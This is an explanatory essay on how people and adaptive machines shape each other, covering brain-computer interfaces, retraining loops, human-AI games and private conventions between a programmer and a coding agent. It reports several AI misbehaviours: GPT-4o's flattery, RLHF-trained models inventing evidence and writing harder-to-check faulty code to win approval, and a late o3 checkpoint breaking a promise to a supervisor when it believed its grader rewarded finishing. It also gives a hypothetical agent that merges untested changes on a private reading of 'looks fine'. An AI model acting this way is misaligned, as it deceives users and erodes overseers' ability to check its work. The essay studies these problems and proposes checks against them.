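Suppose a person contracts a muscle by one unit for each centimetre of cursor error, up to a maximum of five units. With a good decoder, the errors are around 2 centimetres, and a linear fit gives one unit per centimetre. With a bad decoder, the errors are around 10 centimetres, the contraction stays at five units, and the fit gives about half a unit per centimetre. As the decoder improves, the slope of the estimated encoder doubles, although the person has learned nothing.

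Conversely, Waggoner proves that two different users can produce identical estimates. One user responds in the same way throughout, while the other keeps changing in ways that cancel out within each 20-second window, so the fitted formula is the same for both. The data therefore cannot determine what the user was trying to minimise or how the user learned.

This weakens the finding that encoders changed less with the fast decoder, and any conclusion about users' inner costs. It has less effect on the claim that people learned something. The decoder restarted from random weights in every trial, so it cannot explain why people had lower errors in the second block of trials than in the first, under the same eight conditions.

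Waggoner's main remedy is to add small random changes to the decoder:

probed decoder = D + random change

Because the changes don't depend on the user's behaviour, they help to separate the user's response from the effects of the situation. An engineer might, for example, increase the cursor's sensitivity by 5 per cent at random moments and measure how much each person eases off, and how soon. If that response differs between the first day and the tenth, the person has probably changed. Probes make control slightly worse while they last, so an engineer would want to keep them small. Waggoner also suggests models that include the user's hidden state, and longer experiments that restart the decoder less often.

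A similar probe should be possible with an overseer. The programmer's team could put known faults into a small random share of the agent's code changes, remove them after review, and track how many the programmer catches. Because the faults are placed at random, a falling catch rate would point to a change in the programmer rather than in the agent. Nobody in the interface studies tried this, and the programmer would need to agree to it.

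### Retraining an AI on people who react to it

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a situation in which deploying a model changes the data the model later receives. The "distribution map" 𝒟(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. The developer trains on the data, deploys the model, collects new data and trains again.

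Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2020, gave a condition for this cycle to settle. As *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) summarises it, repeated retraining converges if a number L is below 1, and more slowly the closer L is to 1. L bounds how far the retrained model moves for each unit of change in the model people were using. It is small when people's data respond only weakly to the model, or when the training loss curves steeply around its best setting, so that a modest shift in the data hardly moves that setting.

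Suppose a company retrains a coding agent every month to write explanations of the length that programmers currently prefer. What they prefer depends partly on what they are used to:

preferred length = 60 + 0.5 × current length

Here L is 0.5. If the agent starts at 200 words, the next versions write 160, 140, 130 and 125 words, and the length settles at 120. The gap to 120 halves each month, so it falls below one word after seven months. If people adjusted more, with preferred length = 12 + 0.9 × current length, the length would still settle at 120, but the gap would take 42 months to fall below one word. With a multiplier of 1.1, the length would never settle, because each version would make people want a length further from 120 than the current one.

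A slower schedule helps with only one kind of instability. Suppose people react against the agent, so that long explanations make them want much shorter ones:

preferred length = 300 − 1.5 × current length

The length could again settle at 120 words. From 130 words, full retraining goes to 105, then about 143, then 86, with wider swings each time. Small steps stop this overcorrection. If the company moves only halfway to the new preference each month, the length goes to 117.5, then about 120.6, and the swings disappear. But when the multiplier is 1.1, people and the model reinforce each other, and small steps only slow the drift.

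Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the model, much as neural signals drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to cover both sources of change. Outside changes move the stable point, so retraining has to track it. The more strongly people adjust to a model, the more they magnify an outside change. In the first example, suppose an outside trend adds five words to the preferred length every month. The stable length then rises by ten words a month, because people also get used to the longer explanations, and the agent ends up about 20 words behind it. With a multiplier of 0.9, the agent would end up 500 words behind.

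*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) offers some evidence from language models, reporting that its results on retraining them echo the theory's stability results. It also distinguishes a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, from an optimal one, which does best on the data it brings about. Knowing that a model is stable does not tell us whom it suits.

In preference training, the model that predicts people's ratings can become outdated even if the people don't change. It learns from the outputs of an early version of the AI, and as training changes the AI, it has to score outputs unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that retraining this model at intervals, with more weight on old examples that resemble the AI's current outputs, significantly improved results in summarisation and chat.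 Retraining at every update was not necessary. This is a little like recalibrating a decoder as the signal drifts, although the people's original judgements stayed fixed.

The basic theory makes the strong assumptions that people's behaviour depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones, and that a small change in the model produces a limited change in their data. Some later work allows for gradual responses. But an overseer who has spent three months learning one agent's faults will review its replacement partly out of habits formed on the old agent. A developer that retrains the new agent on the first week of approvals will be fitting it to reactions that people learned from the old one.

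## Whose goal the settled pair serves

A pair can settle at a point that suits one side much better than the other, or that suits neither. This can happen even when both sides are people. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play a movement version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse when both are selfish than when both cooperate. Most pairs settled on the selfish solution, but when one person played both sides, using both hands, they found the cooperative one.

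*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments, each with 20 people, that tested where a person and an adapting machine settle. All three used the same game and varied only how the machine learned.

### One game, several places to settle

Each participant moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to choose a number h, with −1 at the left edge of the window and 1 at the right. The machine chose a number m, which the participant couldn't see. A rectangle on the screen grew and shrank with the participant's cost, and the instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

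human's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

Chasnov and colleagues picked these numbers so that the two goals partly conflict and the possible outcomes are far enough apart to tell which one people reach. The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The machine's cost is zero when h and m are both 0. Neither side can bring its own cost to zero alone, because each controls only one of the two values.

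The machine's best reply to any h is to copy it, so m = h. The person's best reply to any m is h = m/3 − 2/15. The Nash equilibrium, where each action is the best reply to the other, is at h = m = −0.2.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses an action knowing how the other will respond. A person who knows that the machine will copy h can replace m with h in their own cost, which becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. The cost is lowest at h = 0.2, which the machine copies, so m = 0.2 too.

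Putting each possible outcome into the two formulas gives these costs.

| Outcome | h, m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other responds | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Human's optimum | 0.1, 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

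Both players would be better off at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium, but neither can improve on the equilibrium by changing strategy alone. The person gains a lot by leading, and the machine does no worse.

### A faster machine helps the person

In the first experiment, the machine lowered its own cost in small steps, much like the decoder in the one-signal model. The experiment tested seven speeds. At the slowest, the machine did not move, and people ended up near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it copied h at once, and people ended up near the equilibrium in which they lead, where their costs were lower.

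In the one-signal model, the learning rates determined whether the pair settled but not where. Here the machine's speed also affected where they settled, because people did not behave like that model's learners, which follow the slope of their own objective as if the other side stayed fixed. People moved the mouse, saw the rectangle after the machine had reacted, and kept whatever made it smaller. If the machine reacts at once, a person who does this is in effect leading it.

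The result at the slow end is less impressive than it looks, because the machine stayed at −0.2, its Nash equilibrium value, and people only had to find the best response to a fixed number.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with other cost functions and with each side choosing up to two numbers. Thirty people played each version. Machines that adapted faster again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the equilibrium in which the person leads. The researchers then showed another 30 people a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, each giving the cost of moving there, instead of only the current cost. These people's choices shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium, and their costs rose when the machine adapted at a middling speed.

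The grid probably misled them because it showed the cost of each move if the machine didn't respond. In the original game, a person at h = 0.2 has a cost of 0.080. A grid would show a cost of 0.044 at h = −0.07, but if the person moves there, a fast machine responds and the cost rises to 0.108. So an accurate display of the present situation can lead a person to a worse outcome if it leaves out how the machine will react.

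### A machine that steers

The second experiment gave the machine a rule, m = L × h + a constant, where m is the machine's move, h is the person's, and L is how far the machine moves for each unit the person moves. The machine ran trials in pairs, changing only the constant, and measured how far the person's choice shifted. It then calculated the best L for itself, assuming the person would keep responding the same way. People responded differently to each new rule, so the machine measured again, ten times in all.

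In theory, this process ends where each side correctly predicts the other's responses, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The pairs moved in that direction, though the change was statistically clear only in how the two sides responded to each other, not in the numbers they chose. The shift benefited the person and left the machine worse off. The machine had a good model of its user, but it chose each rule without accounting for how that rule would change the user's behaviour.

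The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person. It used the rule m = L × h. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different values of L, then moved L toward the one that gave the machine a lower cost. After ten rounds, its costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although L had not quite reached the predicted value.

This works because the person wants m to be large. With L = 1, every move to the right pulls the machine equally far to the right, which makes it worth going as far as 0.2. As L falls, the same move achieves less. At L = 5/11, the two terms in the person's cost that favour moving left and right cancel exactly:

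(2/15)h − (22/75)(5/11)h = 0

What remains is about 0.096 + 0.4h², which is smallest at h = 0, exactly where the machine wants the person to be.

The participants responded almost optimally to the costs they saw, but the machine had changed the rule that produced those costs. The lowest cost they could reach rose from 0.080 to 0.096, and nothing on the screen showed this. They were still better off than at the Nash equilibrium, so when Chasnov and colleagues write "at the human's expense", they mean compared with the start of this experiment.

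These games lasted 10 to 14 minutes, with assigned cost functions and one number for each side to control. The experimenters also made the two sides' goals conflict on purpose. A decoder whose only goal is to get the cursor to the user's target has little to steer the user towards, except perhaps a split of the work that leaves less to the decoder. Chasnov and colleagues add that a person could counter the machine by reasoning about its rule, though they saw no sign of anyone doing so.

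With AI systems, nobody can write down the two cost functions, so it is harder to tell whose goal a settled pair serves. The pair could end up serving the wrong goal in at least three ways: the measure of success may be poor, the overseer's standards may shift, or the machine may take the overseer's reactions into account. Each problem calls for a different remedy.

### A poor measure of success

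Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a name to one version of the problem in neural interfaces. Many newer interfaces have a layer of AI that completes sentences or smooths movements. "Neuroadaptive overfitting" happens when that layer adapts to improve a short-term measure while something the user cares about in the long run gets worse. In symbols, as the assistance a changes,

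ΔP(a) > 0 while ΔG(a) < 0

where P is the short-term measure, such as speed or how readily the user accepts suggestions, and G is a lasting goal that the researchers specify beforehand.

Suppose a speech interface learns which suggested sentences its user accepts. The user wants to say that the new medicine makes mornings difficult, but the interface suggests "I'm feeling fine", and correcting it would take a minute. The user accepts the suggestion, and the interface becomes more likely to offer it again. The user gets through conversations faster but says less of what they mean.

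The definition requires the assistance to change in response to the user, so it excludes a fixed system that helps too much, as well as a drop caused only by decoding errors. To separate these cases, Nagarajan suggests feeding the same decoded brain signals through different assistance policies and comparing both measures. Nagarajan also proposes a gate that lets assistance act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and requires confirmation otherwise. All of this is a proposal, and no experiment has yet shown neuroadaptive overfitting in a person using an interface.

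Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

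OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

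This fits Nagarajan's pattern well, with user ratings as the short-term measure and honest, useful answers as the lasting goal. But the diagnosis is the company's own early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and its account does not separate their effects.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already measured the gap between approval and correctness directly. They trained small language models either to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, or to write programs. For the story task, models that predicted human judgements supplied the reward. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three such tests. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge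 each story answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With one reward, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers about a story before training and 65 per cent afterwards. With the other reward, the share rose from 47 to 70 per cent. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models invented evidence for their answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that people wrote.

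The story results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding what they consider major bugs in the code. Their longer write-up, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model being trained received only the first 482. The model that scored it received none of the story. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Because it usually had no way to find the right answer, it could only improve how convincing it sounded.

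They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judging. Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also cut long inputs short, and that real evaluators often cannot check an answer against a long document.

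The programming result has held up better. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Together, the two papers give little reason to think that ordinary preference training misleads people by default, but they suggest that it can when the evaluator has no good way to check the work.

This adds a third possible explanation for the programmer's rising approval rate: the agent's mistakes have become harder to spot. Mixing old changes into new reviews would show whether the programmer had become less strict, but not whether the agent was making fewer mistakes or ones that were harder to spot.

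### An overseer whose standards shift

Even a measure that tracks the overseer's wishes perfectly can go wrong if those wishes move towards whatever the machine already does. The programmers whose agent settled on 120-word explanations were content with that length partly because the agent had accustomed them to it. If they had been used to 80 words, they would have asked for 100.

There is little direct evidence that this happens to overseers. The closest evidence comes from *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, an experiment in which successive generations of players learned from earlier ones. Players who learned from machines made more machine-like moves than players in all-human groups, and the difference was smaller but still clear three generations later. The groups with machine teachers also did better at the task, so becoming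 more like the machine helped them. The study measured how people solved problems, so it is still a guess that their standards for judging someone else's work would change in the same way.

A shift in standards isn't always a fault. A programmer who comes to prefer the agent's way of handling errors may have learned something, or may just have grown used to it. The approval rate doesn't show which, and the programmer may not know either.

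### A machine that anticipates its grader

A model can also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. In much current training, the grader is an automated process, such as a set of tests. A model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences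 in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to the test.

The researchers then gave a coding task to two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, one saved early in a training run and one saved late. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
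|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developer wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four saved versions and 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

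The evidence comes from one training run with no safety training, and mostly from short tasks. Some details are also unexplained. For example, the early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length.

The late o3 only partly resembles the machine in Chasnov's third experiment. That machine changed its user's behaviour to serve its own goal, whereas the late o3 changed its own behaviour to suit its grader, and the researchers did not test whether it would try to influence the grader. In both cases, a good result (satisfactory scores for o3, a small rectangle in the game) can coexist with an outcome that the person would not have chosen.

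### Better measures and independent checks

The natural reply is that these faults come from how people set up the loop, and that people can repair them by measuring the right thing and having someone outside the loop check the result. The corrected version of Wen's experiment is the best support for the first claim. Once the model and its scorer could both see the story, training for reward also produced more correct answers. This was a single setup, and the improvement had more than one cause, but it shows that a loop can work as intended again after someone repairs the information in it.

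Evidence that independent checks detect a problem is stronger than evidence that they fix it. Wen and colleagues could see that approval no longer matched correctness only because they had a second measure, which was an average of 34 tests per program and, for the story questions, answers that people had agreed on without a time limit. At OpenAI, expert testers noticed something the ratings missed, and the company overruled them. It has since promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good. It published its account within a week of the rollback, too soon to say whether the new checks work.

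Better measures help less when a model's goal is to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that if such a model correctly anticipates what an improved grader will reward, it earns the same reward as a model with the right intentions, and training has nothing to correct. Further training might only teach it more about what the grader rewards. Their method is a kind of independent check, since it examines how behaviour changes with the model's beliefs instead of scoring the behaviour. They suggest using it during training as an early warning, but doubt that it will keep working if future models can recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

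To tell whether the machine was steering them, the participants in Chasnov's third experiment would have needed a record of how well they could do before it changed its rule. People overseeing an AI system might similarly keep an old version and occasionally compare its results with the new version's. They would need a measure that the new version hasn't influenced, so they couldn't rely on the preferences of its regular users, which it may have shaped.

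Suppose the programmer's agent makes 100 changes a month, and 75 of them are correct in both March and June. The programmer approves all the correct ones, plus five bad ones in March and 20 in June. A colleague who doesn't use the agent could take 20 approved changes at random from each month and test them thoroughly. On average, about one would be bad in March and about four in June, even though the programmer's approval rate had gone up. A sample of 20 is noisy, so the colleague would have to repeat the check over several months. The team should also keep the findings out of the agent's training, since an agent that trains on them may learn what this colleague looks for.

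## When a pair develops habits nobody else can read

Suppose the programmer from the earlier sections is in a hurry and answers the coding agent's plan with "looks fine". The full tests take forty minutes, so the agent merges the change without running them. Nothing breaks and the programmer doesn't object, so the agent stores a note that "looks fine" means "skip the tests". The programmer notices, finds this convenient, and starts using the phrase on purpose. Later, the programmer goes on holiday. A substitute reviewer thinks a change is sound and writes "looks fine", expecting the tests to run as usual, but the agent merges it without testing it.

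The programmer and the agent have developed a private protocol, a set of signals and habits that works between the two of them but not for a newcomer on either side. The phrase could just as easily have come to mean "run everything, then merge". It got its meaning by accident, and each later use made that meaning harder to change because both sides now relied on it. The one-signal model behaved similarly when effort carried no penalty. All the settings along a line worked equally well, and a chance disturbance could leave the pair at any of them.

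### How people build a shorthand

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) observed such habits forming between people in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*. They analysed 83 pairs who played an online game with twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. One player saw which figure was the target and described it in a chat box, and the other clicked the figure that seemed to fit. Each figure was the target six times.

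Descriptions got much shorter with repetition. In an example from the 1960s, people first described a figure as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand and ended up calling it "martini". Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure and kept them. A word was more likely to stay in use if a player had used it for only one figure in the first round. Players also shortened their descriptions more after their partner had chosen correctly than after a mistake. In the first round, 75 per cent of the guessers sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4 per cent did in the last. Someone who read only the last round would therefore see the shortest labels and almost no discussion of what they meant.

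*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) tested whether players write less because they are tired or used to the game. The study gave 302 people a mix of figures that came up repeatedly and figures that came up once. Players wrote less only about figures they had already discussed with their partners.

Speakers drop much of their shorthand when their partner changes. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment that replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new person. The paper also cites work in which people who had missed the start of a conversation often couldn't understand the final labels.

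In their own experiment, 92 people played in groups of four, each partnering with the other three in turn. Descriptions got longer at each change of partner, but the first description given to each new partner was a little shorter than the first one given to the previous partner, and each group's labels gradually converged. A team that rotates its reviewers might turn private habits into shared ones in the same way, though the experiment involved only people.

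### Whether language models join in

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Partners described ten tangrams over five rounds, taking turns as describer and guesser.

| Pair | Correct in first round | Correct in last round | Words per description, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
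| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | down to about 30 |

People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as "ice skater", while two copies of GPT-5 mostly described the geometry. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short label that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it reused its earlier wording about as much after a failure as after a success.

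The researchers then told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep shortening its messages. Its messages became as short as people's, and mixed pairs did somewhat better. But mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people, so message length was only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see.

Developers can train models to form conventions. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained in simulated games to balance being understood against using fewer words. In photograph-based games with human listeners, the trained model's messages became 41 per cent shorter over the course of play, and its success rose by 16 per cent. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) also reports improving models' ability to form conventions,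 using examples from natural human conversations.

So private shorthand isn't inevitable when a person works with a language model. A model that always spells everything out is tedious, but a stranger has a better chance of following the exchange. Unlike GPT-5 in these games, the programmer's agent keeps notes for months and can learn from what the programmer lets pass. Those conditions should favour shorthand, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

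### An interface with no agreed commands

The partners in these games at least started with English. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) built an interface that started with no agreed commands and no information about what the user wanted to do. It received the user's signals and observations of what happened next, but no targets, labels or ratings.

Their method scores an interface by the mutual information between the user's commands and the changes that follow:

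score = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

Here x is the command, and s and s′ are the situations before and after it. H(x) measures how varied the commands are. The second term measures how uncertain someone who knows both situations would still be about the command. An interface scores well if people use many different commands and each has a recognisable effect. Reddy and colleagues assume that a confusing interface makes people's commands noisier.

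Twelve people tried to move a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by a random angle. After every ten attempts, an algorithm scored them and chose another angle, testing at most 30. In under half an hour, people were usually moving the cursor fairly straight to the target. The interface tended to settle on an angle close to either zero, which gives an ordinary mouse, or 180 degrees, which moves the cursor backwards.

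A person can get used to either a normal or an inverted mouse, but a visitor who tries the inverted one will send the cursor the wrong way. The method doesn't penalise the inverted mouse for this, because it scores a mapping only on how well it works for the current user.

Reddy also learned to play a simple spacecraft-landing game with hand gestures. After 200 rounds, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. Reddy usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed. The test involved one expert user and an interface with only eight adjustable numbers, but it shows how a person and a machine can develop a set of signals that neither started with.

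### Agents that fail with strangers

AI agents that train together develop private protocols too, and researchers have studied the problem mainly through games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. They trained some agents by self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself. They then recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They used one set to build a rough imitation of a human player for other agents to train with, and the other to build a separate simulated human for testing all the agents.

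Self-play had produced champions at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks a move worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner does something else and they get 1.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

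In a test with 60 people, the agents that had trained with an imitation of human players did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. A pair can therefore score well even if the machine is rigid, as long as the human does all the adjusting.

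Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. They begin with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will agree on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But agents trained separately may each have picked any of the nine, so when paired they score only 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

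Other-Play makes an agent practise under the stranger's conditions. Ordinary self-play looks for strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise their joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where a relabelling swaps things that the rules treat as interchangeable. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers. If I always pull the third lever, my partner's "third lever" is now a random one of the nine, and our agreement is worthless. The odd lever stays where it is under every shuffle, so training favours it.

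Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them. They also tested an extra training task in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
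|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a developer who tested each agent only with its own partner would have seen almost no difference. The prediction task also helped a lot on its own, so shuffling isn't the only remedy. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent.

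Shuffling colours can't remove a convention that treats every colour alike. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", but another could use it to mean "play your first card". Each would do well with its own partner and badly with the other agent. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved more generally that Other-Play doesn't consistently choose between equally good but incompatible solutions.

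### Current agents

Newer systems have largely overcome this problem in the games researchers use to study it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write a program that plays a game. The agents were told to make their program work with programs that other agents had written independently, but they could test it only with copies of itself. Each run had a fresh workspace and a differently worded prompt.

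In one kitchen from a harder version of Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own partner and −55 with a stranger. Other-Play agents scored 122 with their own partner and 4 with a stranger. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored 134 with both. Some gaps between the two scores remained in other kitchens, and weaker models did worse with strangers.

The result depended on the agents' goal. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, more capable models scored higher, but their scores also dropped more when their programs were paired with unfamiliar ones. Greater ability helped the models write programs that worked well with any partner, but it also helped them write programs that worked well only with their own copies. This matters for the programmer's agent, which has every reason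 to adapt to the programmer and has probably never had to work with a substitute.

Written conventions helped as well. Hanabi players have published rules for what hints should mean, and one bot follows them. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points with this bot when the model hadn't been given the rules, and 20.25 when it had. The bot scores 21.05 when it plays with itself. A team could similarly write down what each approval phrase means and give the same page to its agents and reviewers.

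The partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about real work with people. Other recent methods have been tested with people in Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that training with varied partners and kitchens improved play with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good coordination with people, though scores were generally lower than with AI partners. It attributes the gap to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

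### When a private habit matters

Private habits are often useful. Saying "martini" is much faster than giving the long description it replaces, and an assistant that needed every request in full would waste much of its user's time. A brain-computer interface is usually meant to fit one person, so T5's decoder is good if it works for T5, even if it works for nobody else.

A pair's private habits are mainly a problem when they stop a third party from checking the work. Anyone watching T5 can see whether the cursor reached the button, even without knowing how his neurons moved it. "Looks fine" is different because its private meaning determines whether a check takes place, while outsiders see only an ordinary approval in the record.

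By this standard, many private habits are harmless. If the programmer's shorthand for a layout produces a web page, a colleague can look at the page. Shorthand is riskier when it affects approvals, exceptions, or what an agent leaves out of a report, because other people use those records to decide what not to check. Specialist language can be acceptable even in those records if another specialist can read it, as a second doctor can read medical notes that mean nothing to the patient.

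### Looking for a private protocol

The most direct test is to replace either the person or the AI and see what goes wrong. But a new person may be less skilled, and a fresh AI may lack useful knowledge, so it is better to replace each separately and then both together. Suppose a team counts how many of 100 merged changes are correct under each arrangement.

| | Agent with its stored notes | Fresh copy of the agent |
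|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 90 | 80 |
| Substitute | 65 | 75 |

With a fresh agent, the programmer gets 80 and the substitute gets 75. The notes lower the substitute's result to 65. If they had the same effect on everyone, the programmer would get 80 − 10 = 70 with them, but the programmer actually gets 90. The extra 20 is specific to that pair. Some of it may be legitimate personal fit. The substitute's 65 is more worrying, because it means that an agent adapted to one reviewer is worse for another than an agent that has adapted to nobody.

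Returning a person to an old version of the interface can test what habits they have formed with the new one. Reddy and colleagues used data from a typing study in which twelve people selected buttons by eye gaze, first with a standard interface, then with an adaptive one, then with the standard one again. If people do worse in the last stage than in the first, the adaptive interface has probably taught them something that works only there. Sadtler's monkeys also did worse for a short time after returning to their original decoder. The test can miss a harmful habit, because general practice may improve performance enough to hide it.

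These tests can reveal that a private protocol exists without showing what it is. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for the meaning in the record itself. Each time a Hanabi player plays a card, they calculate the chance that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare this with what happened:

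convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

If a literal reading of the hints predicts that 30 plays in 100 will fail and only four do, the gap is 26 percentage points. The gap was about that size for human players in 425 online games. For AI agents trained to read progressively more into hints, it ranged from about 2 to 22 points. Much of the remaining difference between people and the most advanced agents came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one they described. For colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for those agents.

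A large gap doesn't prove that a convention is private. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so a newcomer could learn them. The gap may not even come from a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a large gap. But an investigator can break the gap down by situation to see where to look.

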